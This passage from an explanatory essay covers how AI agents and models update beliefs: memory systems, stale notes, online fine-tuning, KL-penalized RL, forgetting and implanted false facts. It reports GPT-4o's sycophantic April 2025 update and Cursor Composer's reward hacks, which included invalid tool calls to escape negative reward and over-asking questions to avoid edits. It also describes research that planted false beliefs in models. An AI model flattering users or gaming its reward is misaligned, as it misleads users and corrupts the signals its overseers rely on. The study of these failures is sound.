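Xiao and colleagues also tried correcting the error. Correcting only the conversation removed 27.5% of its remaining effect, correcting only the memory removed 70.2%, and correcting both removed 98.3%. These figures may be optimistic for an agent that acts on its beliefs. The planted errors were about a simulated user, who kept talking whatever the model believed, whereas an agent that avoids a service stops getting new information about it.

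### Old notes that outweigh new facts

In the cases so far, the agent gave one early event too much weight. A note that was correct when the agent wrote it can lead to the opposite error if the world has since changed and the agent gives the newer information too little weight. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with long conversations in which a user's preferences change and the agent should follow the latest one.

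Often the agent found the new preference but didn't use it. With the model Qwen3-8B and the memory system A-Mem, the search returned both the old and the new preference in 98.6% of cases, but the agent answered correctly in only 24% of those. With another system, Mem0, accuracy was 53% when the search returned only the new preference and 26% when it returned both. In other cases the search missed the new preference. A third system, LightMem, returned only the old one 71% of the time.

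DeepSeek-V4-Flash did much better when it could read the whole conversation, answering 78% of these questions correctly and relying on an outdated preference in 16%. All seven memory systems in the study increased its reliance on outdated preferences, to between 22% and 49% of questions. Splitting a conversation into separate notes seems to make it harder to tell which statement replaced which.

Keeping several copies of a fact helps an agent resist a planted error, but it also helps an outdated fact survive a correction. If five old notes give a user's former address and one new note gives the current one, an agent that counts notes will choose the wrong address. It needs to know when the user gave each address, and that an address can change.

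Xiang and colleagues also tried two simple prompts with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Telling the model to use its memory only where appropriate helped it handle conflicts between notes and evidence in some setups, but made its personal recommendations worse in every setup. Asking "Are you sure?" after an answer lowered average performance throughout. The model tended to keep answers that its notes had already influenced.

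### When a lesson becomes permanent

None of these experiments ran long enough to prove that a false lesson would last forever, but the speed test can show what that would require. Suppose the new version is faster and an agent can test it once per session. The agent runs the test unless its notes favour the old version. It may save only the latest verdict or the counts of favourable and unfavourable results. It may also run the test in one session out of twenty even when its notes favour the old version.

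| What the agent saves | No tests against its notes | Tests against its notes in one session out of twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Latest verdict only | Every agent ends up permanently wrong | Every agent is wrong in 93% of sessions |
| Counts of results | Two thirds of agents end up permanently wrong | Every agent eventually settles on the truth |

An agent that saves only the latest verdict stops testing at the first unfavourable result, which comes after 2.5 tests on average. Saving the counts helps, because earlier favourable results can outweigh an unfavourable one. But most agents that save counts still stop eventually, when unfavourable results outnumber favourable ones by one. Occasional tests don't help much if the agent saves only a verdict, because after a favourable result it goes back to testing in every session and soon gets another unfavourable one. Only an agent that both saves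 the counts and runs occasional tests is sure to recover.

A false lesson can therefore become permanent if it stops the agent from gathering evidence against it and nothing else supplies that evidence. On the island, the evidence came when one agent happened to try the rock again. A user who insists on the new library would also supply it, as would a second agent with different notes.

An agent may also keep a mistaken note after seeing contrary evidence. It may treat the note as certain and dismiss every contrary result as noise, or reinterpret each result to fit the note, as GPT-5.4 seems to have done with its puzzles. More tests don't help in either case, but deleting the note would, unless the agent has kept records from when it followed the note and can relearn the lesson from them.

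## What does online fine-tuning do with recent feedback?

A lesson trained into a model's weights affects every later session and is harder to delete than a note, so it matters how much each round of training changes the model. In simple cases, the mathematics of that change is the same as for an agent updating a belief.

### The size of a training step

Training uses a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on a batch of examples. The gradient shows how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger, and training moves the weights the opposite way:

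new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

Suppose a model has only one weight, *w*, and the loss on a batch is ½ × *a* × (*w* − *w*\*)². Here *w*\* is the value that suits this batch best, and *a* is the curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends around that value. The gradient is *a* × (*w* − *w*\*), so the rule becomes

new *w* = old *w* + (step size × *a*) × (*w*\* − old *w*)

This is the formula for the running estimate of the build time, with the gain *g* equal to the step size times the curvature. With a curvature of 4, a step size of 0.01 closes 4% of the remaining gap between the weight and *w*\* at each step, so halving the gap takes 17 steps. A step size of 0.25 closes the whole gap in one step. Larger step sizes overshoot, and above 0.5 (2 divided by the curvature), each step leaves the weight further from *w*\* than before. At 0.6, the error grows by 40% per step.

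A real model has billions of weights, and the curvature differs from one direction to another. If the steepest direction has a curvature of 100, the step size has to stay below 0.02, and a direction with a curvature of 0.1 then closes less than 0.2% of its gap per step. The same step size can therefore overweight a batch for one behaviour and underweight it for another. Common training algorithms reduce this problem by adjusting the step for each weight. Even a small step size can produce a large update if training repeats the same batch. Fifty steps at a gain of 0.04, for example, close 87% of the gap.

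### Reward as evidence

Reinforcement learning makes answers that earn a high reward more likely, and developers often add a penalty for departing from the old model. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × divergence of the new model from the old one

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, this time between the two models' probabilities for each possible answer. The ideal new model is

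new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reason is short. With a little algebra, the quantity to maximise turns out to equal β × log *Z* minus β times the divergence between the new model and this ideal one. Training can't change *Z*, and a divergence is never negative, so the best result is to match the ideal exactly.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the formula as Bayes' rule, with the old model as the prior and exp(reward / β) as the evidence. The likeness is clearest in the odds between two answers, A and B:

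new odds = old odds × exp((reward of A − reward of B) / β)

Suppose a model flatters the user in 10% of its answers, and flattering answers earn 0.2 more reward than plain ones. With β = 1, fine-tuning raises that share to 12%. With β = 0.2 it rises to 23%, with β = 0.1 to 45%, and with β = 0.05 to 86%. Halving β has the same effect as doubling the weight *c* in Grether's formula.

But there is no Bayesian benchmark here for how much weight feedback should get. In the speed test, *c* = 1 was correct because the likelihood ratio came from known frequencies. A reward of 0.2 doesn't determine a likelihood ratio, so *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) calls exp(reward / β) a pseudo-likelihood. A developer can compare two values of β but has to judge from the results whether either gives feedback too much weight.

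The effect of repeated training also depends on which earlier model the penalty refers to. If it refers to the latest version at the start of each round, the evidence accumulates, and ten rounds at β = 1 raise flattery from 10% to 45%, the same as one round at β = 0.1. If it always refers to the original model and the reward stays the same, flattery stops at 12%. Accumulation is right when each round brings independent evidence that flattering answers are better, but it counts one piece of evidence ten times when every round repeats the same bias of the same users.

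### What recent feedback leaves out

Recent feedback is rarely independent. The ratings from one week may share a cause, such as an outage, a news story or a small group of very active users. If *n* ratings have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, they pin down the average rating only as well as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand ratings are worth about ten, and so are a million. A company with a huge number of users can therefore be much less certain than its sample size suggests.

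The model also influences the evidence it learns from, since users can only react to what it did. For example, Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, gets a reward that in simplified form is 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* exceeds 25%. But when the model shows nothing, there is no feedback on whether the user would have accepted. If the model learns to underestimate *p*, it may stop making good suggestions and get no feedback to correct the error. This is the hot stove effect, with the error stored in the model's weights.

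The training method still needs data from the current model, called on-policy data. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains that the standard calculation of which way to move the weights is valid only for actions sampled from that model. Each update makes the existing data slightly out of date, so Cursor released a new version of Tab and collected its data every 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Together, these changes amount to about 1% more accepted suggestions, so the model seems to have dropped mainly suggestions that users didn't want.

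### How one text changes unrelated answers

All of a model's answers depend on the same weights, so a training step on one text also changes the model's predictions on other texts. For a small step, the loss on a second text falls by roughly the step size times the dot product of the two texts' gradients. If the gradients point in similar directions, training on one text improves the model's predictions on both, even if the texts are logically unrelated.

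Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, used 1,320 short texts to measure how training on a new text changes a model's other answers. They trained a model on one text at a time, mixed in with ordinary training data. After training on a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, the model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. The effect was much weaker for questions about other themes, such as countries or jobs.

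The key word tended to spread to other answers if the model had given it a probability below about one in a thousand before training, and rarely did otherwise. Showing the model the text three times, 20 batches apart, was enough to produce this pattern. Sun and colleagues tested whether surprise caused the spread by adding intermediate steps to the 48 texts that spread most, which made the key word less surprising. This cut the spread by a median of 75% in one model and about 50% in two others. When they put the texts in the prompt instead of the training data, the link between surprise and spread was much weaker.

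A Bayesian also moves further on surprising evidence, but only in beliefs that the evidence bears on. Fine-tuning goes wrong mostly by changing other beliefs too. More worryingly, the effects can spread to the model's behavior. For 12 facts that a model knew well, *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) fine-tuned the model to give a false answer and never admit that it was false, which made the model behave badly in broader ways. Routine updates can carry a similar risk, because a true report that the world has changed also contradicts what the model knows. The size of that risk is uncertain, since the effect differed when the training text described a coherent world in which the new fact was true, which is closer to an ordinary update.

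### OpenAI's update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects users' reports, including one that the model endorsed a decision to stop taking medication. Models often yield to a user within a conversation, but this update made GPT-4o more agreeable to all users at once.

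The update combined fresher data with changes to memory and the use of feedback, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It calls this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

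The formula with β shows how a new signal could do this without any change in β. Suppose the primary signal scores flattering answers 0.2 lower than plain ones, and user ratings score them 0.3 higher. With β = 0.1 and a model that starts out flattering 10% of the time, training on the primary signal alone reduces flattery to 1.5%. If the reward is the average of the two signals, flattering answers score 0.05 higher than plain ones, and flattery rises to about 15%. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI gave none. The mistake in such a case is misjudging a source, because ratings show whether a user liked an answer, and a developer who treats them as showing whether it helped will go wrong however many ratings there are.

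None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. The standard tests gave good results, and a trial with a small number of users, which relied on the same kind of signal as the faulty one, suggested that they liked the new model. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive user data and released the model. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

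A longer trial would probably have produced more approval. The error therefore resembles lock-in, because ordinary feedback would have supported it. People who looked at the answers themselves prompted the correction, which was quick because OpenAI still had the old weights. Georgetown Law noted three months later that the company hadn't published technical details of its longer-term fixes or arranged independent verification of them.

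### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Tab only suggests the next edit, whereas Composer, the model that Cursor retrains about every five hours, works as an agent. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported these changes from a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the user's code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied reply | −3.13% |
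| Waiting time | −10.3% |

They give no sample size or margin of error, and don't say how many training cycles the comparison covers. The gains are encouraging but modest. Whether an edit survives in a codebase is a better sign of usefulness than whether someone liked an answer.

The model also learned to raise its reward without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. Composer calls tools to read files and run commands. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the model could avoid a negative reward by making an invalid call on a task it was likely to fail, and it learned to do so. The engineers fixed this by counting those calls as failures. The old rule had, in effect, given some negative feedback a weight of zero. In the theory of underweighting, the dangerous case was also one where a signal's weight depends on its content.

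The second hack was harder to spot. Part of the reward came from the model's edits, and the model got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Training therefore favoured asking the user a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Such questions are sometimes useful, but the reward never penalised asking too many, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

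Before each release, Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark CursorBench, and deploys it only if there are no significant regressions. Tests like these can catch a model that has become worse at coding, but are less likely to catch one that has learned to avoid hard edits in real use. Monitoring revealed the second hack.

### Do fast loops spread errors or correct them?

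Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking riskier but also easier to catch. In a simulated test, a hack only raises the score, but real users complain about it, so each hack "essentially becomes a bug report". They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

If a bad change lowers the reward, a five-hour loop can reverse it the same day, while a company that retrains every few months leaves users with it much longer. But if the change raises the reward, the loop reinforces it in every cycle. If people need two days to notice the problem, as OpenAI did after the rollout, a five-hour loop has time for nine more updates in the wrong direction. In the earlier example, where β = 1 and each update started from the latest version, ten updates raised flattery from 10% to 45%.

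Both of Composer's hacks raised the reward, and engineers, rather than the loop, undid them by changing how they calculated it. The loop's speed then helped get the fix to users. Developers also can't always count on users to complain, since OpenAI's trial users liked the flattering model. Coding probably suits fast loops better than conversation does, because bad code tends to fail in ways users notice.

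Fast loops can also hide a slow decline. Suppose a skill that the reward doesn't measure gets 0.5% worse with each version, too little for a test to distinguish from noise. With a new version every five hours, the skill loses about 5% in two days and half in a month. Comparing each version with a fixed older one would reveal the decline, but comparing it only with the previous version might never do so.

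On this evidence, a fast loop corrects errors that lower its reward and spreads errors that raise the reward or leave it unchanged. But the evidence comes from two companies describing their own products, and neither compared a fast loop with a slow one on the same model.

### What new training makes a model forget

Fine-tuning can damage abilities that it never set out to change, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The amount depends heavily on the method. Supervised training makes the model imitate answers that someone else supplies, while reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained models on one kind of task and measured the change on others, including mathematics and safety tests. The table shows percentage points gained on the trained task and lost on average on the others (a negative loss is a small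 improvement):

| Model and trained task | Supervised: gained | Supervised: lost | Reinforcement: gained | Reinforcement: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
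| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

When Chen and colleagues cut the step size of supervised training to a tenth, the model forgot less but also learned less. Making ten passes over the data instead of two didn't close the gap.

The penalty for moving away from the old model made little difference. Reinforcement learning caused about as little forgetting without the penalty (β = 0) as with it (β = 0.05), except in Llama models that learned to follow instructions. Instead, on-policy data protected the old abilities. Supervised training caused far less forgetting when the model generated new training examples at the start of each pass, but a single set of examples from the original model wasn't enough.

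Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, also found that reinforcement learning forgets less, without any explicit penalty. The divergence between the new and old models on the new task predicted the forgetting, explaining 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in language models. Reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already gives and makes the good ones more common, so it tends to find a solution close to the old model, while supervised examples can pull the model much further away. In the small experiment, supervised training on the correct answers that required the least movement caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Chen and colleagues report that the link with divergence doesn't always hold in their own experiments, so it may not be a general law.

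These results favor fast loops, because frequent releases keep the data close to on-policy. Jackson and colleagues give this as a reason for their five-hour cycle. But a model can keep all its old skills and still learn a bad habit. OpenAI used reinforcement learning for the GPT-4o update. Flattery needs no new skill, since any chatbot already gives some flattering answers, and a reward can make them more common.

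Models forget facts more easily than skills when they learn them one at a time. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a small Qwen3 model twenty invented facts in sequence, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled. The final model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 facts when each round of training repeated one bare statement, and 46% when each round used 24 varied examples.

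In a separate test with one original fact and ten later ones, training on varied examples of the later facts raised accuracy on the original by 38 percentage points. Surprisingly, varied examples of the original fact itself made no clear difference. An engineer therefore can't protect a lesson just by teaching it well, because retention depends on how the model learns later facts.

A model can also retain traces of a fact it seems to have forgotten. O'Neill and colleagues looked at facts from the repeated-statement runs about which the model now got every question wrong. Training had made the bare statement of each fact more probable, and a median of 69% of that increase remained. A false lesson could likewise disappear from a model's answers but leave a trace in its weights.

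### Whether later training removes a false fact

Implanted falsehoods can be much more robust than those facts if the training presents them well. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents supporting a false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. The model then used the cake claim in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. It usually held to plausible claims when told in a prompt that it had just learned something false, and through four turns of debate with a model that pointed out the contradictions. In a second model, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

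Beliefs in blatant falsehoods were weaker. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. Beliefs based on claims in the prompt were weaker still and often collapsed under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept facts from their prompts, which strengthened these beliefs, but not enough to withstand a user who kept objecting. An error in the weights can therefore resist evidence that would correct an error in the context.

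Those tests challenge a model without retraining it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested further training. They taught models false capitals, such as Berlin for France, and then continued training on text that didn't mention those countries. In one study of a Qwen model, false answers rose from 121 to 146 of 165 prompts.

Training on the true capitals restored the models' direct answers. After 2,048 updates, they preferred the right capital in at least 96% of comparisons. Tian and Rizoiu then had the models play a game. A simple program had to pick a country's capital from eight cards, using only a model's answers to seven questions of the form "Is the capital one of these four cities?" With the corrected models, the program picked the right card 10.8% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. With models that had learned only true capitals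 and then received the same extra training, it picked the right card 88.4% of the time.

The two rounds of training seem to have damaged the models' ability to use the fact, rather than leaving the false belief in place. The program picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, and the models' yes-or-no answers had become almost random. The damage was far smaller when the false statements had appeared beside the true ones instead of replacing them, and game accuracy in that case was 82.7% after correction. The severe result comes from three runs of one model. In Llama and Gemma, the extra training harmed even models that had never learned a falsehood.

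A vague false impression can also outlast its details. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people over various fire offences, and had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. As training went on, the number of replies giving the figure 183 fell from 22 to 3 of 48. But in tests of whether the model's figures were above 50 or 100, wrong results rose from 78 to 86 of 96. Training on unrelated text also led to 68 wrong results, so the posts explain only part of this, but checking only for "183" would have made the error seem nearly gone.

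These experiments all planted facts in openly available models, most of them small. None tracked whether a habit learned from user ratings survives later rounds of training, which is what a company that keeps training on user feedback most needs to know. The GPT-4o case doesn't show this either, because OpenAI restored the old weights instead of trying to train the flattery out.

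## What are the arguments for updating less than Bayes' rule prescribes?

Bayes' rule gives an agent the best average results if its prior is right and it knows how strong each piece of evidence is. Few agents meet both conditions. Some can't apply the rule precisely, so it matters whether updating too far does more harm than updating too little. Others apply it perfectly to a set of hypotheses that are all false, and then the rule itself can lead them to wrong conclusions.

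### Bets that only an overreacting agent accepts

To compare the cost of the two errors, von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2024), in *The Perils of Overreaction*, imagine an opponent who wants the agent to lose as much as possible:

1. The opponent and the agent start with the same, correct prior.
2. The agent sees a signal. The opponent knows how likely each signal is and how the agent responds to it, but not which signal the agent saw.
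3. The opponent offers a menu of actions whose payoffs depend on the truth.
4. The agent takes the action that looks best to it, or declines them all and gets 0.

The opponent can exploit the agent if, for every *K* above 0, some menu gives the agent an expected payoff of −*K*, averaged over the signals it might see. One menu with a negative expected payoff is enough, because the opponent can multiply every payoff by the same positive number without changing what the agent chooses.

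Suppose a speed test is right 80% of the time. A favourable result should raise the agent's probability that the new version is faster from 0.5 to 0.8, but the agent overreacts and moves to 0.95 (*k* = 1.5). The opponent offers a bet that wins 1 if the new version is faster and loses 10 if it is slower. At 0.95 the bet looks worth 0.45, so the agent accepts. The true expected value is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10, or −1.2. After an unfavourable result the agent declines, so its average loss over both results is 0.6. With payoffs a thousand times larger, the average loss would be 600. An underreacting agent that moves only to 0.65 values the original bet at −2.85 and refuses it.

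In this model, the opponent can exploit any agent that overreacts to even one signal, but not an agent that underreacts to all of them. The underreacting agent still accepts some bad bets. Suppose a bet wins 2 if the new version is faster and loses 1 if it is slower. After an unfavourable test, the agent puts the probability that the new version is faster at 0.35 when it should be 0.2, so it accepts the bet even though the true expected value is −0.4. But it also accepts the bet after a favourable test, when the expected value is 1.4, and on average it gains 0.5.

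Adding another bet to lure the agent away from the good one after a favourable test doesn't help the opponent either. If the agent prefers the new bet at a belief of 0.65 but not at 0.35, the new bet's advantage grows with the probability of the claim, so it is even better at the correct belief of 0.8.

This result is a reason to update less than Bayes' rule prescribes if the agent can't control its updates precisely. No opponent of this kind can exploit an agent that follows Bayes' rule exactly. But an agent that aims for *k* = 1 and lands anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5 will sometimes overreact, and von Beringe and Whitmeyer show that occasional overreaction is enough for the opponent to exploit an agent. With the same imprecision, an agent that aims for *k* = 0.5 lands between 0 and 1, so it never goes past the Bayesian belief.

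### The limits of that protection

The result compares the underreacting agent with one that has no information, which is a low standard. Suppose the bet after the favourable test wins 1,000 or loses 2,000. It is worth 400 on average, but the agent puts the probability of winning at 0.65, so it values the bet at −50 and declines. Such missed gains can be as large as an overreacting agent's losses. An agent that underreacts to a warning about the backup and deletes a database is also no worse off by this standard, because it would have deleted the database without the warning too.

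Better evidence can even make an underreacting agent worse off. Whitmeyer shows this with the action that gains 20 or loses 30, again from a prior of 0.5. One test moves a Bayesian's belief to either 0 or 0.75. A more informative test replaces the 0.75 with two equally likely beliefs, 0.625 and 0.875. A Bayesian earns 5 on average with either test. An agent with *k* = 0.5 also earns 5 with the first, but only 4.58 with the second, because it wrongly declines the action after the result that would move a Bayesian to 0.625.

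The protection also depends on what the opponent knows. An opponent who could see the speed test's result could offer the bet that wins 2 or loses 1 only when the result was unfavourable, and the underreacting agent would lose 0.4 on average. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer contrast their setting with the Dutch book, an older argument for Bayes' rule in which a bookmaker sees the evidence, knows the agent's mistaken belief, and can offer bets before and after the evidence arrives. Such a bookmaker can make a guaranteed profit from any agent that departs from Bayes' rule in either direction.

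Evidence may be planted by someone who knows what the agent saw. Smaller updates limit how far each planted item moves the agent, but they don't make the agent safe, because planted evidence should get no weight. An agent that gives it half the weight of honest evidence is still overreacting.

Finally, the result applies only to a single decision. The agent that gives half weight to good news and full weight to bad news never overreacts, so this opponent can't exploit it, but over many speed tests it still settles on a false belief.

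### When every hypothesis is wrong

The long-run theorem in favour of underweighting assumes that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true. If none is (misspecification), a Bayesian with a short list of hypotheses settles on the one whose forecasts are closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. If two tie for closest, it may never settle.

Suppose the speed test is worthless and favours each version half of the time, but the agent believes that it is right 60% of the time. Its two hypotheses predict 60% and 40% favourable results, and both are equally wrong. By chance, one kind of result will be ahead, and the lead tends to grow with the number of tests. After a thousand tests it averages about 25, which a trusting Bayesian treats as near certainty. The table gives the chance that an agent is more than 99% sure of one answer or the other:

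| How the agent updates | After 1,000 worthless tests | After 100,000 worthless tests |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, trusting the test | 73% | 97% |
| A tenth of the weight on the log-odds scale (*c* = 0.1) | under 0.1% | 72% |
| Half the Bayesian move (*k* = 0.5) | 2% | 2% |
| Bayes' rule, starting with a 50% belief that the test is worthless | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A low *c* only delays the false certainty. With *k* = 0.5 the agent never settles, and in the long run its belief is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, which makes it a poor estimate but seldom a confidently wrong one.

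Bervoets and colleagues prove a more general result for agents whose *k* shrinks as observations accumulate, for example from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3. These agents' forecasts approach the best weighted average of all their hypotheses, whereas a Bayesian's forecasts approach those of the best single hypothesis. With a constant *k*, the beliefs keep fluctuating, but they stay close to that average if *k* is small.

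Better forecasts don't always come with truer beliefs. Suppose the new version is faster and wins two thirds of its tests, but an agent wrongly expects a faster version to win 10% of the time and a slower one 90%. If the agent follows Bayes' rule, it becomes certain that the new version is slower. If its *k* shrinks, it ends up forecasting the correct win rate while giving the truth a probability of only 7/24, or 29%.

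Another agent interprets the test in the right direction but expects a faster version to win 90% of the time. It becomes certain of the truth if it uses Bayes' rule, but its belief in the truth stops at 17/24, or 71%, if it underreacts with a shrinking *k*. The underreacting version forecasts the test results perfectly in both cases. Bervoets and colleagues conclude that underreaction brings the agent's belief closer to the truth only when Bayes' rule would have missed the truth.

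### A market that rewards underreaction

*Under-reaction* (Massari, 2025) compares Bayes' rule with weaker updating by having two traders compete for wealth. They have the same information, hypotheses and patience, and trade in a market where they can bet on every possible outcome. One follows Bayes' rule and the other updates with a constant *k* below 1.

In Massari's example, an event happens half of the time, but the traders consider only two frequencies, 40% and 70%. The Bayesian becomes certain of 40%, which is closer to the truth. The other trader has *k* = 0.2. When it is nearly certain of 40%, each occurrence of the event multiplies its small remaining belief in 70% by 1.15, and each non-occurrence multiplies it by 0.9. An occurrence and a non-occurrence together multiply it by 1.035, so the belief recovers. For a Bayesian, the factors are 1.75 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.875, so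 the belief shrinks toward zero.

The underreacting trader's forecasts therefore keep moving around 50%. They are more accurate on average than a constant forecast of 40%, and the Bayesian eventually loses all its wealth. With these numbers, the ratio of its wealth to the other trader's falls by about 1.6% a round, halving roughly every 45 rounds.

Massari's result holds only if some blend of the hypotheses is more accurate than any single one, which in this example happens at any true frequency between 40% and 70%. The trader must also underreact strongly enough, which here means *k* must be below 2/3. Above that, the trader's belief in 70% may also shrink toward zero.

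If one of the hypotheses is exactly true, neither trader drives the other out of the market, but the underreacting trader may end up with much less wealth. With two equally likely hypotheses, *k* = 0.2 and equal starting wealth, Massari's formula guarantees that trader only 1/32 of the Bayesian's wealth.

### Tempered updating

Statisticians who worry about misspecification usually apply a different discount. Tempered updating raises the likelihood to a power *η* below 1:

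new belief ∝ old belief × likelihood^*η*

The symbol ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. With *η* = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule, and with *η* = 0 the agent learns nothing. On the log-odds scale, *η* multiplies the evidence, so it is the weight *c* in Grether's formula. Bervoets and colleagues show that with a short list of hypotheses, a tempered agent ends up with the same beliefs as a Bayesian. In Massari's market, a tempered agent would also become certain of 40%, but more slowly than a Bayesian.

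Tempering can help when the list of hypotheses is long and flexible. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, used Bayes' rule to choose among curves of increasing complexity. Half of the data points lay exactly at (0, 0), and the rest were scattered randomly around the flat line *y* = 0. That line was the right curve and was among the hypotheses, which were wrong only in assuming that the noise was the same everywhere.

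In an experiment by Grünwald and van Ommen, Bayes' rule chose wiggly curves that predicted badly when given 100 data points. As the sample grew, it chose more complex curves that predicted even worse. Bayes' rule did very well once they removed the noiseless points, and so did tempering with *η* at about 0.4 with all the points included.

Bayes' rule fails here because it can favor hypotheses that forecast well together even when each is far from the truth. Many wiggly curves pass close to (0, 0) and disagree elsewhere. Their combined forecast is confident at that point and vague everywhere else, which fits the uneven noise better than any single curve with constant noise can, so these curves keep their weight.

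The two discounts deal with this kind of misspecification in opposite ways. A low *k* keeps a blend of hypotheses, which is useful if the blend forecasts well, while a low enough *η* makes the agent settle on the best single hypothesis, which is useful if the agent needs one good curve. Grünwald and van Ommen note that in their example, ordinary Bayes forecasts well by the logarithmic score, which judges the whole probability forecast, but does badly at predicting the average value of *y*.

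The right *η* depends on the truth, which the agent doesn't know. Choosing it by Bayes' rule doesn't work, because that again rewards the blend and gives values near 1. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, tries a range of values and scores each by how well single hypotheses, drawn at random from the tempered belief, predict the next observation. They cite later work in which SafeBayes substantially outperformed Bayes' rule on several real datasets. But its guarantees require fairly restrictive conditions, and the *η* it selects can depend on the order of the data.

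Other methods of choosing *η* have problems too. In *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, Zafar and Nicholls (2024) studied a model of how words change meaning. The model is misspecified and benefits from tempering. They chose the lowest *η* at which the real data still looked plausible under the fitted model. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that this check can't distinguish between values of *η* in a standard linear model with bell-shaped noise.

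The choice of *η* often hardly affects forecasts. In *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove that once beliefs have concentrated around one answer, all values of *η* within a fixed range give nearly the same predictions. The value can still matter in small samples. They also point out that tempering doesn't correct over- or underconfidence caused by a wrong model.

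### Fixing the model instead

The main objection to all these discounts is that an agent should state its doubts explicitly and then follow Bayes' rule. In the last row of the table on worthless tests, the agent starts out 50% sure that the test is worthless. One favourable result moves its estimate from 0.5 to 0.55, the same as with *k* = 0.5. But this caution adapts to the evidence. As results accumulate, the agent recognises a worthless test and stays near 0.5, while with a good test its doubt fades and it learns at nearly full speed.

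The same applies to correlated evidence. If ten web pages all copied one favourable 60/40 test, tempering with *η* = 0.1 gives the correct belief of 60%. But if the pages report ten separate tests, the correct belief is 98%, and the tempered agent is still at 60%.

Discounting new evidence without knowing which way the agent errs can also make the error worse. An agent that mistakes an 80/20 test for a 60/40 one moves from 0.5 to 0.6 when it should move to 0.8. Halving its update leaves it at 0.55. If the world changes, giving new evidence less weight can also make the agent slower to notice.

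Grünwald and van Ommen's analysis partly supports this objection. They show that tempering with a small enough *η* is equivalent to using Bayes' rule on a different model that contains the truth. But the agent couldn't write that model down, because its formula includes the true distribution. In the paper's *Supplementary material*, they add that when the goal is to understand the data, an *η* far from 1 is mainly a sign that the model needs changing.

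Massari answers that widening the set of hypotheses has drawbacks. If one of the original hypotheses is true, a Bayesian that also considers every blend of them learns more slowly and loses its wealth to the underreacting trader. Very different models may also be impossible to combine into one. And a Bayesian that is certain its set already contains the truth has no reason to widen it.

The first of these replies is the strongest, but it doesn't apply to the case that favours underreaction. When the true frequency is 50%, a Bayesian who considers every value between 40% and 70% will settle on 50%. The underreacting trader's forecasts keep fluctuating, so this Bayesian eventually takes its wealth. The other two replies are weaker because the underreacting trader already averages its models' forecasts, so a Bayesian could consider such averages too, and because a designer can extend the list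 even if the agent sees no reason to.

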